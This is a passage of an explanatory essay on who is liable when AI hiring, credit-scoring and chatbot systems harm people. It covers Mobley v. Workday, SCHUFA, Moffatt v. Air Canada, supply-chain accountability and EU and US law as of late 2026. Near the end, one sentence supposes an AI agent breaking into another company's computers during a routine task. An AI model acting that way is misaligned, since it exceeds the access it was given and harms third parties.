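US discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it was none of these because it only sold software. Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 for lack of detail, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After Mobley added detail, Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead in July 2024. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they plausibly describe a breach of the law.

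Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she ruled that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She relied partly on an older case in which an appeals court held a company liable as an agent after it calculated an employer's pensions using life-expectancy tables that gave men higher payments than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the pension company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

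At the hearing, the judge had asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell the employers that buy it. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening, which these employers don't. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had intended it. The employers might still be liable for disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, but the vendor would not be. Unlike the responsibility gap that philosophers debate, this gap would exist only because of how the law defined an employer.

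Workday also cited an earlier ruling that employees can't sue individual supervisors as agents. The judges in that case thought such lawsuits unnecessary, because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Lin saw no sign that Workday's customers had that kind of control over its tools.

Her ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet, removes everyone over 40 and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider has any part in deciding whom to hire. By Mobley's account, Workday did take part, because its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

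Much software falls between these examples. An employer that tells a program to reject anyone with less than five years' experience is using it like a spreadsheet. If the developer trains the program on the employer's past hires and it learns to prefer similar applicants, that preference comes partly from the employer and partly from the developer's decision to use those hires. Lin postponed deciding how far the employers' preferences, rather than Workday's algorithms, caused any disparity.

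The judge dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally. Mobley argued that the company knew about its software's harmful effects, but the law requires more than knowledge. He may bring the claim back if he finds evidence of intent. Most of the case is therefore about disparate impact, so the applicants need evidence about outcomes across large numbers of people.

### The age collective

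In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join his age claim as a collective action. Only people who sign up take part, whereas a decision in a class action can cover everyone in a defined group who doesn't opt out.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday said that nobody could meet this description because it didn't recommend or screen out applicants. But it also told the court that one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought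 that a person with a low rating could count as someone Workday's AI didn't recommend.

She applied the spreadsheet distinction again. An applicant can't join if the software rejected them using only criteria the employer had chosen, even though the rejection went through Workday's platform.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, and that the invitation might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold the invitation. She also ruled that applicants didn't have to prove they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want a court to stop the practice need to show only that injury, but their qualifications could matter if they want money.

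The ruling was preliminary, and the standard of proof was low. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people whom Workday had screened with tools from HiredScore, a company it bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

### The 2026 rulings

Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law as Workday does, so a higher court might overturn her decision. That would remove the age claim even if the software proved to be biased. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July because an appeal at that stage would not move the case forward.

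On 22 June Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to people who lived and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the applicants alleged Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Workday argued that an agent's liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. An applicant may therefore be able to sue the developer without first proving a case against each employer.

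She also allowed one woman, who has had cancer and asthma, to argue that the tools could infer illness from medical leave and other gaps in employment. She rejected a new claim about Asian American applicants only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

The applicants did worse when they asked for evidence. Workday says publicly that it tests its products for bias, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on 29 May that it didn't have to hand over its test data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so both were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential dealings with its lawyers out of court. A fact sheet that mentioned the tests did not waive the privilege, because it did not disclose the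 results.

Keeping test results privileged has a legitimate purpose, because a company may decide not to test if it expects every bad result to become evidence against it. Some New York employers similarly paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them. But privilege also lets a company advertise its testing while keeping the results from people who say the product harmed them.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone to work together on a solution. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the court decided in July that Workday did not possess the data just because it was stored on Workday's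 servers, since customers keep it in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely open under its contracts.

Beeler did order Workday to give the applicants the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. These reports might show whether Workday knew of any disparities, though they describe only one employer.

### What the court has still to decide

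On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. It says that two companies built the three tools at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It adds that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the 15,000 people who joined.

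Workday's most interesting argument is that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That would be expected even if the tools were biased, because most applications fail at any employer.

It would be better to compare interview rates by age. Suppose employers without the tool interview 10% of applicants under 40 and 9% of older ones, while employers with the tool interview 10% and 6%. Most people in every group would report a rejection, but older applicants would get interviews noticeably less often from employers that used the tool. Other differences between the employers might explain the gap, but the gap would still be a reason to investigate the tool.

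The applicants' expert made no such comparison for age, because the data the applicants had obtained didn't include ages. Workday also says that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Both points weaken the applicants' case, but neither shows that the software is fair. The test results are privileged, and the applicants' records belong to hundreds of separate employers.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If the applicants win, they will still have to prove that the software disadvantaged them. If they lose, a lawsuit may cost people with good individual claims far more than they could recover.

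### A credit score and a chatbot

The EU Court of Justice faced a similar dispute about a credit score. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the results to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman the court called OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but withheld the facts it used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

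This dispute led to the December 2023 ruling, in case C-634/21, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German judges who referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The EU court was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

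This is close to Lin's reasoning about the vendor that secretly screens out graduates of Black colleges. In both cases the judges considered how the supplier's output affected people, and wouldn't excuse the supplier because someone else formally made the decision. But the SCHUFA ruling depends on how lenders behave. If one bank refuses everybody below a certain score and another treats the score as one of ten factors, the same calculation might be a decision for the first bank's customers but not for the second's. A person refused a loan can't easily tell which kind of bank they applied to.

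In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer sued the business that deployed a chatbot. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral in November 2022 and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its policy, published on another page of its website, did not allow the reduction after travel.

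British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled against Air Canada in February 2024. It called the airline's attempt to blame its chatbot "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is convincing. Air Canada had chosen to answer customers with a chatbot, and Moffatt had dealt only with the airline. If another company had built the chatbot badly, the airline could try to recover the money from that company. A passenger would find it much harder to identify the supplier and sue it over a few hundred dollars.

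Courts can hold a supplier liable without releasing its customer from liability. Lin's ruling made Workday a possible defendant alongside the employers, and SCHUFA's duty to explain its score doesn't remove the lender's duties.

### Why supply chains blur control

All three cases involve a short chain of companies. Many systems now involve longer chains, as Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023). A start-up might build a hiring product on a language model rented from a large AI company, run it on a third company's servers and sell it to an employer through a recruitment agency. Data passes between all of them, and the result depends on how their services work together.

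Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out that each company can usually see only part of this chain. They call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". The employer knows the agency but perhaps not the start-up, and the AI company may have no idea that anyone is using its model for hiring. A supplier can also change its service without the employer doing anything, so an update to the AI company's model may change the employer's screening. The companies may also be in different countries, which makes it harder for one regulator to question them all.

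In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They suggest working out who can answer for what by grouping the records a forum might need into four layers. In the hiring example, the layers would look roughly like this.

| Layer | What a forum could ask about | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The model's training data and test results | The AI company |
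| Application logic | The prompt, the documents the model can consult, the threshold for a warning | The start-up |
| Human oversight | What the recruiter saw and why they agreed | The recruiter |
| Governance and redress | The reasons for using the product, and how the employer handles complaints | The employer |

The layers are useful because they assign each question to someone who has the evidence. They also expose choices that look purely technical. For instance, software that checks a model's answers against reliable documents needs a threshold for how much support an answer must have. Chaturvedi and colleagues hold that someone has to justify and record the choice of threshold, because a lower one lets more errors through.

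But separate accounts of each layer can leave a gap when two layers together cause a harm. If the model slightly favours confident-sounding résumés and the start-up's prompt asks for "natural leaders", the combination could push many good candidates to the bottom of the list without either company having tested it. Chaturvedi and colleagues present their framework as a synthesis of other people's research and have not tested it in a working organisation. They rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality, so there is little good evidence yet about which arrangements work.

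### Who can fix a fault most cheaply

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor sells screening software to 100 employers, and a defect makes it unlawfully reject some good applicants. The harm to those applicants is $2,000 a year at each employer, or $200,000 a year in total. An employer could detect the defect with a $5,000 test, while the vendor could fix it for everyone for $50,000.

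If the law makes only the employers pay compensation, each owes 2,000 and would have to spend 5,000 to avoid it, so none of them tests in the first year and the harm continues. If the vendor has to pay instead, it owes 200,000 and can avoid this by spending 50,000, so it fixes the defect and saves 150,000 net in the first year.

Employers that expected to use the software for three years might pay for a test, since the defect would cost each of them 6,000 over that time. But if all 100 did so, they would spend 500,000 in total to find the same fault, ten times what it would cost the vendor to fix it.

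A common objection is that contracts can solve this problem whoever the law makes responsible. If each employer paid the vendor 500 to fix the defect, the vendor would receive its 50,000 and every employer would be 1,500 better off. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on the cheapest solution regardless of who is legally responsible at the start.

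Bargaining is difficult here, though. The employers don't know about the defect because none has tested for it. Even if they knew, each would prefer to let the other 99 pay. The applicants, who suffer the harm, have no contract with the vendor.

Contracts can also undo a good rule. A vendor that is liable by law might require every customer to reimburse it for whatever it pays out. Each employer then bears the 2,000 again, and nobody has a reason to fix anything. A large employer might refuse such a term, but a small one will probably have to accept it or go without the software.

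Making the vendor liable also works only if the vendor expects to pay. Most rejected applicants never learn that software scored them. If only one in five of those harmed received compensation, the vendor would pay 40,000, and ignoring the defect would be cheaper than fixing it. In this example, the fix is worthwhile only if the vendor would otherwise pay at least a quarter of the compensation. Rules about notice and evidence therefore affect how careful a developer will be as much as rules about who is liable.

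A stronger objection is that some harms come from the customer's own settings. Suppose 10 of the 100 employers set the software to reject anyone with a career gap of more than six months, which excludes many people who have been ill. This also causes 2,000 a year in harm at each of them, or 20,000 in total. The vendor would have to spend 50,000 to check every customer's settings, but each employer could change its own for 100. The employers should pay for this harm, because a liable vendor would find it cheaper to compensate people every year than to prevent it.

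Lin's distinction between Workday's AI and the criteria that employers choose fits this reasoning fairly well. The distinction is harder to apply to default settings. If the vendor ships the software with the six-month rule switched on and most customers never look at it, the vendor could prevent the harm by changing one line. A court could hold both the vendor and the employer liable to the applicant and let them dispute their shares afterwards. The applicant would then not have to work out whose choice mattered more, and both companies would have a reason to check the setting.

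### European law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

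This helps claimants answer the excuses that software companies have long used, but only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient could use it against the maker of diagnostic software that missed their tumour, but they would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, not just that it made a mistake. Mobley could not use it to claim for a rejected job application, nor could OQ for a refused loan.

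In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, that might have helped people with financial losses more. It would have made negligence claims under national law easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and letting courts presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with financial losses still depend mainly on each country's own rules, along with EU privacy and discrimination law.

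The AI Act divides preventive duties between developers, which it calls providers, and deployers. It counts software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on welfare benefits as high-risk. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the developer's duties.

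The Act also entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. This could recreate OQ's problem, because the deployer may not know how the system works. The developer's duty to supply usable instructions should help, but general instructions may not be enough to explain one person's score. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. As with Uber's fine, the money doesn't go to the people affected.

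Under changes that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May 2026, the Act's duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A rejected job applicant in Europe therefore may not be able to rely on these duties yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that they have applied since 2 August 2026, which was the Act's original date for uses such as hiring.

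### American law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so discrimination cases depend on older statutes. The federal government has reversed its attitude to those statutes during the Workday case. In 2024 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law could cover Workday. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department then attacked the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule in its 2026 opinion.

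The statutes remain in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and private individuals can still sue under it, as Mobley is doing. But they have to find the money and evidence that a federal agency could have supplied. The effect could be greater if a court accepted the Justice Department's constitutional argument, which would threaten the claims about race and sex. The claims about age and disability rest on separate statutes.

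States have tried to fill some of the gap. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. It required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. That should help more people discover that a decision about them was automated, but it gives developers less reason to look for defects before anyone complains.

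The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). This would suit a case in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing a routine task. It may not help a job applicant who gets a low score because of bias, since the developer and the employer meant the model to score applicants. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
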